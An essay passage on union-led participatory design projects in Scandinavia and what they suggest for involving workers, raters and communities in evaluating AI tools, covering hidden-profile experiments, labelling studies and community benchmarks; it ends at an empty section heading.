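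In May 1978 the local union turned its experience into demands. Management should do long-term planning and keep repair work within the company. Rationalisation should not reduce the need for skilled repair staff or lead to incentive pay or the measurement of anyone's work. Other demands concerned future design projects:

- The union could negotiate a project's directives before it started and would have to approve the design methods.
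- Investigations would cover employment, the work environment and work organisation as well as technology and cost.
- The union would receive the resources for a parallel, independent investigation, and the company would count the expense as part of its investment.
- Participants would get the training that the union considered necessary.

Ehn and his colleagues did not evaluate the long-term effects. Ehn relies instead on a 1988 report by Brulin, from a later project at the State Railway, which credited developments at Örebro to the union's perspective, its use of the collective agreement and a real dialogue with management. By then the shop also had a new managing director whose ideas about efficient organisation largely matched the union's. The same agreement might have achieved much less without that appointment.

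### Building up knowledge in Denmark

The Danish DUE project (1977–80), whose name stands for democracy, development and computers, focused on building knowledge within unions. Small local unions could not do this without help, so the early projects used a strategy that Kyng (1996), in *Users and computers*, calls "local action based on central support".

In Denmark, much of that support consisted of one-week courses. Between 300 and 500 shop stewards and other interested workers attended each year for 13 years, or roughly 4,000 to 6,500 in total. Bødker (1996), in *Creating Conditions for Participation*, reports that participants spent much of the week in groups, planning what their own union could do immediately. They also studied the potential and problems of computers, how companies develop systems, technology agreements and cases from other workplaces.

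The DUE researchers developed two simple teaching methods. One was the "true story", which presented criticism of an existing system as an account of what had happened at a workplace, so people could follow it without technical training. The other was a visit to a workplace where people with similar jobs already used computers. Both let workers learn about a system before their own employer installed it. The attendance figures show that many unions wanted this knowledge, but not how often participants changed a system after returning to their own workplaces.

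### The method in six steps

The projects differed in their details, but a union could follow the same sequence today. For example, nurses with doubts about an automatic handover tool might proceed like this.

1. **They start from a familiar problem.** For example, they make telephone calls every night because the note does not say who will follow up a blood test. Everyone on the ward can contribute to this discussion, including those who know nothing about language models.
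2. **They study it in parallel with management's project.** Union representatives may still sit on the hospital's own committee, as they did at Örebro, but the investigation group decides for itself which questions matter.
3. **They bring in outside experts.** A computer scientist helps to organise the study but works for the group, so the nurses can refuse a question that interests only the expert.
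4. **They consult other members.** Group members take their ideas back to the ward and collect objections. Bødker describes what can happen without this step: participants in ordinary design projects often cannot even call a meeting with colleagues during working hours, yet others treat their words as the opinion of "the users".
5. **They turn findings into demands.** The finding that nurses spend too long on the telephone gives the hospital nothing definite to accept or reject. A demand that every open task must carry a responsible person's name does.
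6. **They negotiate.** A good agreement settles the immediate problem and also makes the next investigation easier, for example through access to documentation or paid time for a data shop steward.

The order of the steps matters most at the beginning. At first, the Norwegian project tried to go straight from a survey to demands, and the Örebro union accepted management's question and wanted only to check the answers.

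### Common interests or a conflict?

The second step, a separate investigation, is based on the assumption that unions and managers want different things. Many Scandinavian reformers of the time disagreed and followed the sociotechnical approach, which meant designing technology and the organisation of work together, often by giving a small team joint responsibility for a set of tasks.

In the 1960s, LO and the Norwegian employers' federation ran a joint programme to make working life more democratic. According to Bjerknes and Bratteteig, the employers wanted rationalisation and better organisation, while LO wanted to give workers more power. Similar experiments began in Sweden in the late 1960s. Martin points out in *Unions, the Quality of Work, and Technological Change in Sweden* that Taylorist work had become unpopular with managers as well as workers. Employers had trouble with recruitment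 and absence, and unions worried about health, safety and the loss of skill, so both sides had reason to experiment.

Ehn reports that the experiments produced interesting ideas but that management and the unions disagreed about what to do with them. Management wanted to solve its staffing problems and control wages better, while the unions wanted influence at several levels of the company. In 1975 the Swedish employers' confederation started its own programme, which gave shop-floor teams more independence but left the hierarchy above them unchanged. In Ehn's view, this strengthened management's overall control.

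Kyng reproduces a comparison of the sociotechnical and union-based traditions by the researcher Jørgen Bansler. In this comparison, the sociotechnical tradition aims at job satisfaction and participation, deals with workers as individuals, and assumes that they share interests with their employers. The union-based tradition aims at industrial democracy, deals with workers as groups, and assumes that the two sides have opposing interests. Ehn calls the sociotechnical position a harmony view because it attributes conflicts to misunderstandings that good analysis can remove. He still considers the sociotechnical methods very useful for analysing work, and he adds that the approach later became more participatory.

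The Örebro case gives each side some support. Missing tools and spare parts cost the railway money and irritated the workers, so a manager and a repair worker could both gain from a better storeroom. For such problems, the harmony view is right, and an honest exchange of information may be enough. But the two sides disagreed about timing each step of the work, because the union had just got rid of pay by output, and a system that recorded standard times for every job could have brought it back. More discussion would have clarified that disagreement without removing it. Unions also found it useful to describe what they had won in terms of harmony. In its commentary, LO calls the data agreement a "cooperation agreement", although the employers had signed it with an organisation that had done its own research to bargain with them.

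The two views lead to different practical choices for a union facing an AI tool. If nurses and managers both want fewer errors in handover notes, the hospital can simply collect error reports from everyone. If the hospital also plans to use the time saved to cut staff, nurses have a reason to withhold some of their findings until they have an agreement.

### Why the results are hard to explain

Most of these accounts come from people who took part. Ehn worked on DEMOS and Kyng on DUE, Nygaard led the Norwegian project, and Elgsaas helped steer it. They know details that an outsider would miss, but they also had reason to remember the projects as worthwhile. Bjerknes and Bratteteig add that the projects started from strong unions, so a weak union could follow the same steps and achieve less.

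None of the projects had a comparison group. At Örebro, for instance, nobody asked 14 similar repair workers to study the problem individually for the same number of hours, with access to the same experts. The members of the investigation group talked to one another, but they also chose their question, had more than a year to study it, and received expert help and the backing of a national union. The law also changed during the investigation. From January 1977, Sweden's Joint Regulation Act let unions start negotiations on any production issue and see the documents that management relied on. Any of these factors could have contributed to the halt.

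The same difficulty affects larger claims. Elgsaas and Hegna write that Norwegian workplaces mostly introduced computers in the 1970s and 1980s without conflict between employers and employees, and they attribute this largely to the unions' involvement and the new law. But Norwegian unions and employers had long settled disputes through national agreements, which might have prevented conflict even without data shop stewards.

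The workers who had to search for tools and spare parts probably knew about the shortage before the project found it. Management could have learned of it by asking each worker, in private, what wasted the most time. Its project groups had interviewed workers, but about the steps in their jobs. The choice of question therefore explains this finding better than group discussion does.

The threat to skill was harder for one person to see. A worker who checked the timing of his own job might find nothing wrong. The danger became clear only to someone who looked at many such jobs together and knew what the system would do with them. Discussion could help with that, and so could a single well-informed expert. The alternative plan needed more cooperation, because it had to fit together tasks that different people performed. The demand for a halt had to come from an organisation that management was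 obliged to answer.

The Norwegian project offers the nearest thing to a controlled comparison, because it changed its method while keeping the same union and four workplaces. At first, researchers wrote documents that local representatives could not use. After the change, the representatives chose the problems and wrote their own reports. This is fairly good evidence that local control made the research more useful to the unions, although the local groups also had a textbook by then and much more time. It is weaker evidence that their findings were more accurate.

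The cases show that such work is possible. Metalworkers and repair workers with little or no training in computing learned enough within a year or two to question a planning system and propose another way of organising the work. Örebro also shows that a basic problem can stay off the agenda for years despite interviews and seats on a committee.

Local groups were less successful at getting different technology. Kyng writes that conditions in the factories, including the systems available to buy, limited the unions more than the researchers had expected. A group could oppose a program or reorganise the work around it, but could seldom get a better one. The researchers' next large project, UTOPIA, therefore set out to design new tools with graphic workers.

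## Can people show knowledge that they cannot state or rate?

Before the UTOPIA researchers could design tools for newspaper workers, they had to learn how people laid out a page. Many newspapers then used paste-up. A graphic worker cut out printed strips of text with a knife and fixed them to a base sheet alongside the headlines and pictures. The finished sheet served as the model for the printing plate.

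Ehn, who led the project, found that typographers could name their tools and materials and describe the usual order of work. They picked up the body text with the knife, placed it at the bottom of its area, lined it up, and then fetched the headline if there was no picture. But they could not say how they handled the knife, and had to make up a page to explain it.

### Ehn's argument from Wittgenstein

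Skill with the knife is tacit knowledge, which Ehn explains using three examples from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Anyone who knows the height of Mont Blanc can state it, and Ehn sees the order of steps in page make-up as knowledge of this kind. He compares handling the knife to using the word "game", which most people do correctly though they would struggle to define it. He compares recognising a good layout to knowing the sound of a clarinet, since no description can replace hearing one.

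The argument depends on the view that knowing a rule means being able to act on it in ways that other practitioners accept, and being able to notice when someone has broken it. Apprentices learn typography by working with typographers who correct their mistakes. A written rule can help, but the apprentice still has to apply it to a new page, and a second rule about how to apply the first would itself have to be applied. At some point, a typographer has to know what to do without another rule. Wittgenstein called shared activities like typography, with their words and rules, "language-games".

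Ehn concludes that designers cannot rely on workers' statements. He argues that workers need a way to use their skills while the design can still change, and that designers need to take some part in the work. He also makes the stronger claim that practical understanding "defies formal description". This is harder to defend, because a typographer may be unable to state a rule that someone else could work out by watching, or that a program could learn from examples. But his advice to designers depends only on the weaker claim that interviews leave out much of what workers know.

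### From diagrams to cardboard

UTOPIA ran from 1981 to the mid-1980s. Lundin's *Designing Democracy* (2011) puts the number of participants at about fifteen. Five of them were members of the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union, four in Stockholm and one in Aarhus, according to *Co-operative Design* by Bødker, Ehn and colleagues.

Ehn (1992) recalls in *Setting the Stage for Design as Action* that the researchers began in the standard way, by interviewing people and drawing diagrams of the existing and future systems. This method assumes that users can state their needs completely and that designers can turn those statements into a correct specification. But Bjerknes and Bratteteig write that the descriptions were too abstract for users and designers to communicate through them.

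Designers and graphic workers then visited other workplaces, trade shows and suppliers together, and spent much more time teaching each other about their fields. They also took the traditional tools of the craft as their model. *A Tool Perspective on Design of Interactive Computer Support for Skilled Workers* sets out this approach, which starts from the work itself and aims for tools that workers use with skill and control. The paper criticises the usual practice of starting from the flow of data because it makes people, machines and materials look alike.

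From 1982 the team also built mock-ups, which were cheap models of equipment that did not yet exist. Göransdotter (2024) describes cardboard boxes, handwritten labels and slide projectors, which let people work as if the new technology had already arrived. The mock-ups included wooden mice and paper menus, and a sequence of slides could show how the screen would change as someone worked. Ehn calls the method "design-by-doing".

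In one example, a typographer made up a page at a mock-up of a future workstation. He said the screen should be bigger because he needed to see a full two-page spread, which an interviewer might also have learned. But he also demonstrated "cropping" a picture as he spoke of it, so the designers could see what he meant, and he could show that he got a well-balanced page with one version of the design but not with another. The designers knew that screens larger than 22 inches with more than 2,000 by 2,000 pixels were very expensive, so the group could weigh his request against its cost before anyone had written a program.

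Another mock-up was an empty box with "desktop laser printer" written on top. In 1982 such printers existed only in advanced research laboratories, and typographers found the idea of a cheap one "unreal". The box reminded them of the proof machine, which they had used to print trial copies of pages in the days of lead type, and they could see how a new machine might do the same job better. This idea needed both groups, because the typographers had never heard of laser printers and the designers had not worked with a proof machine.

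The mock-ups probably helped, but UTOPIA is weak evidence that they alone made the difference. The team introduced them along with the visits and the extra time for learning, and nobody continued with diagrams for comparison. Motivation may also have mattered. Ehn reports that most users in these projects found design work boring, sometimes so boring that they stopped taking part, and acting out a day's work is livelier than checking a diagram.

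The project's main product was nevertheless a written specification for the supplier, Liber. Liber built a pilot system but ran short of money before finishing a commercial product. UTOPIA also published requirements in 1983 that, according to Lundin, workers used in collective bargaining and local negotiations. Some of what the typographers showed the designers could therefore be written down afterwards. Mock-ups may be most useful for finding out what to put in the specification.

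### Florence: a system that nurses kept using

UTOPIA's workers tried out their tools in a laboratory, and Bjerknes and Bratteteig suggest that this may have weakened the project's influence on real workplaces. Their own project, Florence (1984 to 1987), tested its designs on hospital wards. The designers wanted systems that nurses would use every day, based on the nurses' own knowledge and terms. The team chose nursing partly because it combines manual and knowledge-based work and because nurses constantly deal with other professions.

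Two wards took part, so that the design would not be based on one ward's habits. Physicians and nursing assistants joined the project group, and the nurses' professional federation had a representative on the steering committee. Nurses and designers taught each other about their work, much as in UTOPIA. The project produced two prototypes and then a pilot system, which staff kept using after the project formally ended.

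In *The memoirs of two survivors*, Bjerknes and Bratteteig describe the last evaluation meeting for a small, rather simple system designed to support cooperation among nurses. The nurses found it useful but could not fully explain why. They had been working with the designers for some time and may have wanted to be kind, so their continued use of the system is better evidence of its usefulness than their praise. Their use of it doesn't show that joint design was necessary, however, since an outside company might also have produced something useful.

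The project's local design also had limits. The pilot would have been more useful if it had worked with the hospital's other computer systems, but that was beyond the project's means. Bjerknes and Bratteteig concluded that designers can build a system around a whole profession but still have to tailor it to each workplace.

### The case for comparisons

The nurses' verdict in the Florence project looks rather like a rating, because they knew the system was good but could not give all the reasons. A supporter of preference-based training could reply to Ehn that comparisons collect exactly this kind of knowledge.

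Researchers developed methods for training AI on human comparisons partly because people can recognise some behaviour that they cannot specify. In 2017, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind wanted a simulated robot to do backflips. People recognise a backflip at once, but few could write a formula that rewards the right movements. The team showed a person pairs of short video clips and asked which was better. After about 900 choices, which took less than an hour, the robot could do backflips.

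Ehn's own account supports this reply. He doubts that typographers could explain good layout except through examples of good and bad pages, and a set of comparisons is a collection of such examples. He also counts the ability to tell correct from incorrect work as part of knowing a rule. His criticism applies to specifications, which someone has to put into words. A reward model learns from people's choices, so they don't have to state what they know.

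Comparisons even have an advantage over mock-ups here. When the typographer showed how he balanced a page, a designer had to work out what he was doing and turn it into requirements, and could have got it wrong. Preference-based training skips this step. If experienced nurses consistently prefer notes that help them see when a patient is getting worse, a model may learn to write such notes even though no one has described what the notes have in common.

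### What finished answers leave out

Asking a nurse to compare two notes can capture her judgment of them, but much of her skill lies in what she does before and after reading a note. She might prefer note B to note A when she reads both on a screen in a quiet room. On the ward, she reads the note on her way to the first bed and needs to know about a patient's allergy before she gets there. Note B may have the right facts in the wrong order for her round.

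The problem may also be in the handoff between colleagues. Before the hospital introduced the tool, perhaps the nurse going off shift would stop to tell a colleague that the man in bed four "isn't himself tonight". Now she approves the automatic note and goes home. A rater could compare two accurate notes and choose the better one without anyone noticing that the conversation has disappeared.

Workarounds, the unofficial ways people get round a system's faults, are even less visible. If the note is slow to include new test results, nurses may keep a paper list in their pockets. A designer could learn a great deal about the tool from that list, but a rater choosing between two notes has no reason to mention it.

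Better ratings could recover some of this. A developer could ask nurses to judge a note at the end of the shift, when they know whether it helped them, or record how they edit the tool's drafts. A nurse who moves the allergy to the top shows what she wants without having to explain it. But edits only show what happens inside the document, so the developer would still learn nothing about the paper list or the missing conversation.

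### One person's skill and shared knowledge

The typographer at the mock-up could crop a picture without his union's help. For skills that one person has, acting out the work may be all that matters, and a developer could get the benefit by paying a skilled worker to spend a day with a mock-up. The examples of the screen and the cropped picture are therefore not evidence that a group adds value.

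Some knowledge is divided between workers. Andersen's *UTOPIA and the Metainterface* describes how newspapers laid out pages before computers. An assistant editor sketched the page, and a graphic worker then decided exactly where the text and pictures went. The editor knew what the sketch was meant to achieve and the graphic worker knew how to make it fit, so neither could have shown the whole process alone. New equipment let assistant editors place text and pictures directly, which removed the graphic worker from the process. To find out what the page would lose, a designer of such equipment would need to see both of them at work.

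UTOPIA also had methods for this. Göransdotter writes that journalists joined graphic workers and designers in acting out future work with the mock-ups. Bødker and colleagues mention a kit of waxed cards for modelling different ways of organising the work. Participants could use such a kit to try out who does what and in which order, which a single workstation cannot show.

A group is useful for this purpose when its members do different jobs. Eight night nurses might demonstrate much the same skills, while a nurse, a physician and a nursing assistant could show where information gets lost between them. The Florence project found that the users on even a single ward were not a uniform group. A union that organises only one occupation may therefore struggle to reveal shared knowledge, and UTOPIA itself served the newspapers' typists badly.

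Unions may still matter because workarounds often break official rules. A nurse who keeps patients' details on a paper list may not want to demonstrate this to her employer or the employer's supplier. She may be more open in a session that her union runs, particularly if the union controls what happens to the recordings. This is plausible, but neither UTOPIA nor Florence tested it.

An experiment could separate these effects by giving several sets of nurses the same tool and the same number of hours. Some would rate notes on their own, some would act out a shift on their own, and others would act it out with colleagues in the same job or in different jobs. If the nurses who acted on their own found as much as the mixed groups, working in a group would have added little.

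Acting out work also takes people away from their jobs, which rating largely avoids. Kristiansen's *Methods in Design of Groupware for Health Care Use* reports on two studies of a nurse-call system. One used rapid ethnography, a short period of fieldwork, and the other used workshops with role play. The fieldwork demanded less of the hospital, because nurses had to leave their normal work to attend the workshops. Both studies led to publications on redesigning the system. Watching people work can thus reveal some tacit knowledge while demanding less of the workplace, although an observer can only see people use the tools they already have.

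### Acting out work with AI

Lawyers and computer scientists used role play to develop an AI system well before current language models. In American civil cases, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents, and lawyers traditionally read every document to decide which were relevant. Computer scientists wanted to automate this review with programs that learn from examples.

Delgado, Barocas and Levy (2022), in *An Uncommon Task*, studied how lawyers and computer scientists worked on the problem between 2006 and 2011, at a research venue hosted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The organisers built the work around an extended simulation of a legal case, which let lawyers see what the programs could and couldn't do and let computer scientists see how lawyers searched for facts. The lawyers largely set the goals of the evaluation, and the organisers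 repeatedly refused to simplify the task for the programs. The exercise also led people to question how well lawyers did the job by hand.

A court case first used the new method in 2012, and by 2015 some influential judges were recommending it for cases with large numbers of documents. The account relies on archives and on interviews with people who took part, so it may overstate the simulation's role. It does show that individual judgments and role play can serve different purposes in the same project. The programs learned from examples which documents were relevant, while the simulation helped the two professions agree on what the program should do and how to measure its success. The lawyers took part as a convened group with high professional standing, without a union.

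UTOPIA's method needs to change for language models. A cardboard box could stand in for a laser printer because the designers knew what a laser printer would do. Nobody can list in advance all the mistakes a language model will make, so a paper imitation of a handover note would show how nurses use notes but not how the tool fails. However, it is now easy to give nurses the real model to use with invented patients.

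In such a session, one nurse could play the nurse finishing a shift and enter the facts about six patients into the tool. A second nurse, who has not heard those facts, would take over with only the tool's notes and act out the first hour of her shift, during which a physician phones to change a medication. Observers would record each time she stopped, asked a question or wrote something down. The developer could then show the same notes to separate raters. If they favoured a note that had left her searching for a missing dose, the session would have exposed a fault that the ratings missed. If they marked that note down, the ratings alone would have been enough to catch the fault, at lower cost.

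## Do groups find failures that individuals miss?

Suppose an AI tool's handover note lists a patient's usual dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. The night nurse knows the patient has hardly eaten for two days, and the pharmacist knows warfarin can act more strongly in people who eat little. Either of them could read the note alone and see nothing wrong. If they talk, they may realise that the tool left out the fact the physician most needed to know, that the patient has hardly been eating.

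A group might therefore find more failures because its members know different parts of a problem, much as the danger of ISA-KLAR at Örebro showed only when someone looked at many jobs together. But a group might also find fewer, because people in meetings tend to discuss what everyone already knows and only one person can speak at a time.

### Facts that only one member knows

Psychologists study this question with hidden profiles, tasks in which the best choice becomes clear only when group members combine what each knows. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, define them as tasks on which groups can outperform individuals.

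In a hidden profile, four nurses might have to choose between two note-taking tools. Tool A has eight advantages and four drawbacks, and tool B has four of each. Every nurse learns about all of A's drawbacks and all of B's advantages, but only two of A's advantages and one of B's drawbacks, different ones for each nurse. Each nurse therefore sees two advantages and four drawbacks for A, against four advantages and one drawback for B, so she prefers B, even though the four together know enough to see that A is better.

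In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus published the classic experiment of this kind. Groups of four students chose among three invented candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information, 83% of the groups picked the best candidate. When the researchers divided the information among the members, about 18% did, although each group as a whole still had all of it.

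Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups whose information was divided among members were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups with divided information also mentioned more of the facts that members shared than of the facts that only one member held, by about two standard deviations, a very large gap for research on behaviour. Groups that brought up more of the unshared facts made better decisions.

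These experiments measure the quality of a single decision and compare groups with better-informed groups, so they do not show that separate raters would do better. In the example of the two tools, all four nurses prefer B, so no way of counting their ratings could lead to A, the right answer. But a developer who collected facts and not just ratings could still find it without a meeting, by asking each nurse to write down everything she knows about both tools and merging the four lists.

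Experiments suggest that almost half of all groups would still choose wrongly even after sharing all the relevant facts, because people give more weight to facts that support the choice they came in with. Appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the choice the group favours can help. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but also had more personal conflict. The benefit may shrink when the facts that everyone knows point more strongly to the wrong option.

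### Long lists and waiting turns

Looking for failures often means making a list rather than choosing between options, and people working alone are good at making lists. Researchers usually test this by comparing a group that talks with a "nominal group", the same number of people working separately. They merge the separate lists and remove duplicates.

In 1987, Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe reviewed 22 such comparisons. The nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the other four, which used pairs, showed no difference. In their own experiments, groups of four that talked produced roughly half as many ideas as four people working alone, and fewer good ideas in total.

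To find the cause, Diehl and Stroebe put people in separate rooms and used signal lights to let each person speak only while the others were silent. Output fell sharply even when participants could not hear one another. Waiting to speak was therefore enough to cause most of the loss, without embarrassment or laziness. Eight nurses in a meeting about a handover tool would also have to take turns, although looking for AI failures is not the same as brainstorming.

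*Comparing focus groups and individual interviews* (Guest, Namey and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised experiment on a more ordinary kind of discussion. The participants were 350 African American men in Durham, North Carolina, according to *Learning about focus groups from an RCT*, an account from FHI 360, where several of the researchers worked. The researchers assigned 310 men to 40 focus groups and the other 40 men to individual interviews. The same person led every session and asked the same 13 questions.

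One question asked for the most common health problems in the city's African American community. The focus groups named 32 different problems and the interviews named 31. Of the 36 problems named in total, 27 came up in both formats, five only in groups and four only in interviews. The two formats therefore produced almost the same number of different problems per session, although the groups used nearly eight times as many people.

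Interviews produced 0.78 items per man and groups produced 0.10, but this difference exaggerates the advantage of interviews. People soon start to repeat what others have already mentioned, so 310 interviews would hardly have produced the 240 different health problems that this rate implies.

The researchers also counted how often men disclosed sensitive experiences that nobody had asked about. Of ten such topics, two came up only in focus groups and none only in interviews. Mental illness came up 15 times in the groups and six times in the interviews, but the groups again included many more men, so the rates were about five mentions per hundred men in groups and 15 per hundred in interviews. One man's openness may have encouraged others to raise the two topics that came up only in groups, but with only 40 interviews, their absence there could easily be due to chance.

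Writing can reduce waiting because several people can answer at once. *Comparing Interview and Focus Group Data Collected in Person and Online* describes a later study of 24 focus groups and 48 interviews about pregnancy. The themes did not differ significantly between sessions held in person, by video and in writing. Groups that wrote were more likely to include a dissenting opinion than groups whose members could see each other, but the researchers made many comparisons and treat this result cautiously.

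### Discussing labels

Several studies have tested how discussion affects work closer to AI development. In labelling, people assign categories or scores to texts, and developers use these labels to train or test models.

In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) used discussion to improve the instructions that raters follow. Their raters judged either how similar two words were or how toxic an online comment was, with 50 items for each task. Each rater marked the range of scores that seemed acceptable instead of picking a single score. A wide range meant the rater found the item ambiguous, while ranges in different places meant raters disagreed.

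The researchers measured disagreement by comparing the overlap between two raters' ranges with the overlap expected by chance. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 1, one rater marks 0.2 to 0.4 and another marks 0.3 to 0.7. The second range covers 0.5 of the first. Because the second range is 0.4 wide, it would cover about 0.4 of the first by chance, so the first rater's agreement with the second is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1.

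Forty people then discussed items in groups of two or three. Each discussion had to end with a guideline that would prevent similar disagreements, such as "Demeaning or condescending statements are likely to be toxic." The researchers removed duplicates and added six guidelines to the instructions for the word task and five to those for the toxicity task. New raters, working alone, used the longer instructions. Disagreement fell by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for toxicity on the 10% of items that had caused the most disagreement. Across all items, the guidelines had no significant effect.

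A tenth of 50 is only five items per task, and extreme scores tend to become less extreme when new people repeat a measurement. That probably doesn't explain the whole result, because raters who received extra context instead of the guidelines showed no significant fall in disagreement on the same items. A more serious gap is that nobody tested guidelines written by people working alone, so the benefit may have come from asking people to write a rule, with or without discussion. Some rules were also too narrow or vague to help elsewhere, and on the most disputed word pairs they made individual raters less certain.

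Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) went further in *Annotator in the Loop* by letting small teams talk throughout the project. They hired two teams of four people to label 11,973 comments from news sites for qualities such as curiosity and moral outrage. Team members discussed examples during training, which led the researchers to revise the definitions. The annotators then labelled comments separately and met weekly to discuss difficult ones.

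The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict. For five qualities, they could compare the teams with crowd workers who had labelled similar data from a written template, with no chance to give feedback:

| Quality | Earlier crowd workers | Small teams |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive reasoning | 0.314 | 0.435 |
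| Curiosity | 0.193 | 0.625 |
| Empathy | 0.217 | 0.442 |
| Alienation | 0.309 | 0.544 |
| Moral outrage | 0.300 | 0.532 |

The teams agreed more on every quality, with alpha higher by an average of 0.248. But discussion was only one of many differences. The researchers interviewed candidates and looked for people who could explain their reasoning clearly. They paid at least $15 an hour for 17 hours a week over ten weeks, and gave everyone several hours of training. They also used a model to select comments likely to show the qualities, which can itself affect alpha.

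Two earlier pilot studies, each with 40 crowd workers, show how much the definitions could matter. In the first, alpha ranged from 0.09 to 0.25. After the researchers refined the definitions, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.43 in the second, and agreement rose for almost every quality without weekly meetings. The highest score in the second pilot was just below the teams' lowest. The researchers used the pilots to choose six qualities from more than 20, so the two ranges may not cover the same qualities.

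### Why agreement is not accuracy

Higher agreement would not prove that a team had found more. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues point out that alpha does not measure label quality. Eight nurses could all approve a handover note because they had all overlooked the same missing dose. People with similar backgrounds may also agree more easily, and nobody on the teams described their politics as centrist or right of centre.

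Disagreement can also be informative. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) asked experts to re-examine their labels for 47 English comments that might be toxic. The experts had originally given identical answers for between 34% and 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted different but equally right answers as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of the comments for every question. Two different answers could both be right if, for example, one expert described an insult to a president and another an insult to his government, and the comment contained both.

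When two nurses check a note for failures, one may notice that it omits an allergy and the other that it gives the wrong time for a test. If they have to agree on the note's main fault, the developer could lose a correct finding. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes disagreements that shrink when raters get more context, expertise or time from differences of opinion that remain. Discussion can help with missing context, but a group has no reason to leave a real difference of opinion out of its report.

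*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) tested whether AI models could simulate expert discussion, which might save developers money. The test used 336 statements that two experts had first labelled differently and then discussed until they agreed. Two copies of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, each started from one expert's label and debated for up to ten rounds. They reached the experts' final answer only about half the time. If the experts always settled on one of their two original labels, choosing between those labels at random would have done as well. In this test, the experts' discussion produced information that the simulation could not recover, though a newer model might do better.

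### What communities add to a test

*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat et al., 2026) describes Samiksha, a community-built test of health chatbots carried out in India in 2025. The researchers first interviewed five civil-society organisations, most of which had already used chatbots in their health work. They drew a list of topics from the interviews, and 15 paid workers then wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam.

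Many of the questions involved families and local beliefs as well as medicine. One woman, whose relatives were urging her to have another child, asked whether she could give birth normally after a Caesarean. Another person asked what to do when older women at home said to breastfeed a baby immediately but hospital doctors prevented it. Others asked whether papaya leaves help with dengue, or how to control diabetes without tablets. A medical exam would seldom include such questions, and a chatbot could give correct facts about breastfeeding but no usable advice for someone whose family and doctors disagree.

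Native speakers rated answers from three models and recorded spoken reasons for their ratings. Two AI judges rated the same answers and gave almost all of them high marks. The human raters were stricter about missing information, subtle errors and weak use of the local language. Their scores correlated at only about 0.13 with the AI judges' scores, which correlated at about 0.40 with each other. The human raters could still be wrong, and they reported that accuracy was hard to judge.

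The project shows the value of letting people with local knowledge write the questions, but it does not test the effect of discussion, because the workers wrote and rated individually. It also had no outside raters for comparison. Even without meetings, shared examples narrowed people's ideas. After the coordinators gave a sample question about snakebites, several workers wrote about rat bites.

Wikipedia uses AI models to flag edits that may damage an article. In *Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024), 12 Wikipedia editors spent a week building a set of 757 edits for testing such models. Each editor first labelled an edit alone, as damaging or not and as made in good or bad faith. The editors could then see one another's labels and notes, discuss the edit, and choose a shared label by consensus. The system also kept the individual labels.

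Editors disagreed early on about an edit that added links to an article that already had too many. Some thought this made the article harder to read, while others saw no real damage. The discussion showed that the researchers had never properly defined "damaging", so the editors wrote a new definition, under which an edit that makes an article neither better nor worse is not damaging. In another case, someone split one link into two. Some editors cited a style rule against this, while others thought the text read better. The editors' confidence suggests a real difference of opinion.

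The clearest example of a missed failure is a picture of a coffee product from Southeast Asia. One editor saw nothing wrong with adding it to an article. An editor from Singapore had left a note saying that the company logo made it a copyright violation, and the first editor agreed. The editors solved this small hidden profile with only a written note. Raters who never meet could exchange such notes too, if the developer let them read one another's reasons.

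The finished set also reversed the ranking of two models. Revert-Risk, the newer model, usually beat the older ORES when its developers tested whether it predicted which edits other people would undo. ORES did better on the editors' labels, giving a damaging edit a higher risk score than a harmless one 84% of the time, compared with 79% for Revert-Risk. In one case, Revert-Risk flagged an edit that repaired vandalism, because the vandal kept undoing the repair.

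That is a real failure of the model, but it was probably found more because the question changed than because of the discussions. The editors judged whether edits caused damage, while the earlier test only recorded whether someone had undone them. Editors who judged damage separately might have produced the same ranking. In the final set, 43% of the edits each had a label from only one person.

In a more direct check, the researchers compared Wikibench's shared labels for 90 edits with labels that single editors had given the same edits for an older project. The labels differed for 33 edits. Five other editors then discussed these 33 without seeing either label, and their conclusions matched the Wikibench labels more often than the older ones. This suggests that the Wikibench discussions captured a wider consensus. The comparison does not measure accuracy, and it compares a group with one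 person instead of several people working separately.

### The missing comparison

AI developers often look for failures through red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Searches of recent AI research turned up no study that compared the failures found by testers who discussed a model in groups with those found by an equal number of people testing the same model separately.

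*Reality Check* (2025) asserts that small groups of experts learn faster than individuals and so find subtler faults in less time, but it does not test this. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) classifies earlier exercises as individual, such as a 2022 exercise in which Ganguli and colleagues had crowd workers test models, or team-based, such as a 2023 competition run by Schulhoff and colleagues. These two exercises had different tasks and participants, so their results cannot show what teamwork added. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports that academic red-teamers often work independently when they think up possible risks.

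The claim that users find failures that experts miss has better support. *WeAudit* (2025) reports that ordinary users often find harmful biases in image generators that expert auditors overlooked. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) attributes such discoveries to daily use, which takes people into situations that planned tests do not cover. Kuo and colleagues mention the Twitter users who discovered that the site's automatic cropping favoured light-skinned people over dark-skinned ones.

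*Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) points out that these users often decide together what to examine, while crowd workers in a conventional audit carry out assigned tasks without discussion. But the users also have more experience of the system and may far outnumber the crowd workers. One user can find a fault by accident, and others can then confirm and publicise it. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) noted that researchers had done little to analyse how users work together. The users' discoveries are therefore good evidence for involving users, but only weak evidence for bringing them together to discuss what they find.

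### When a meeting is worth its cost

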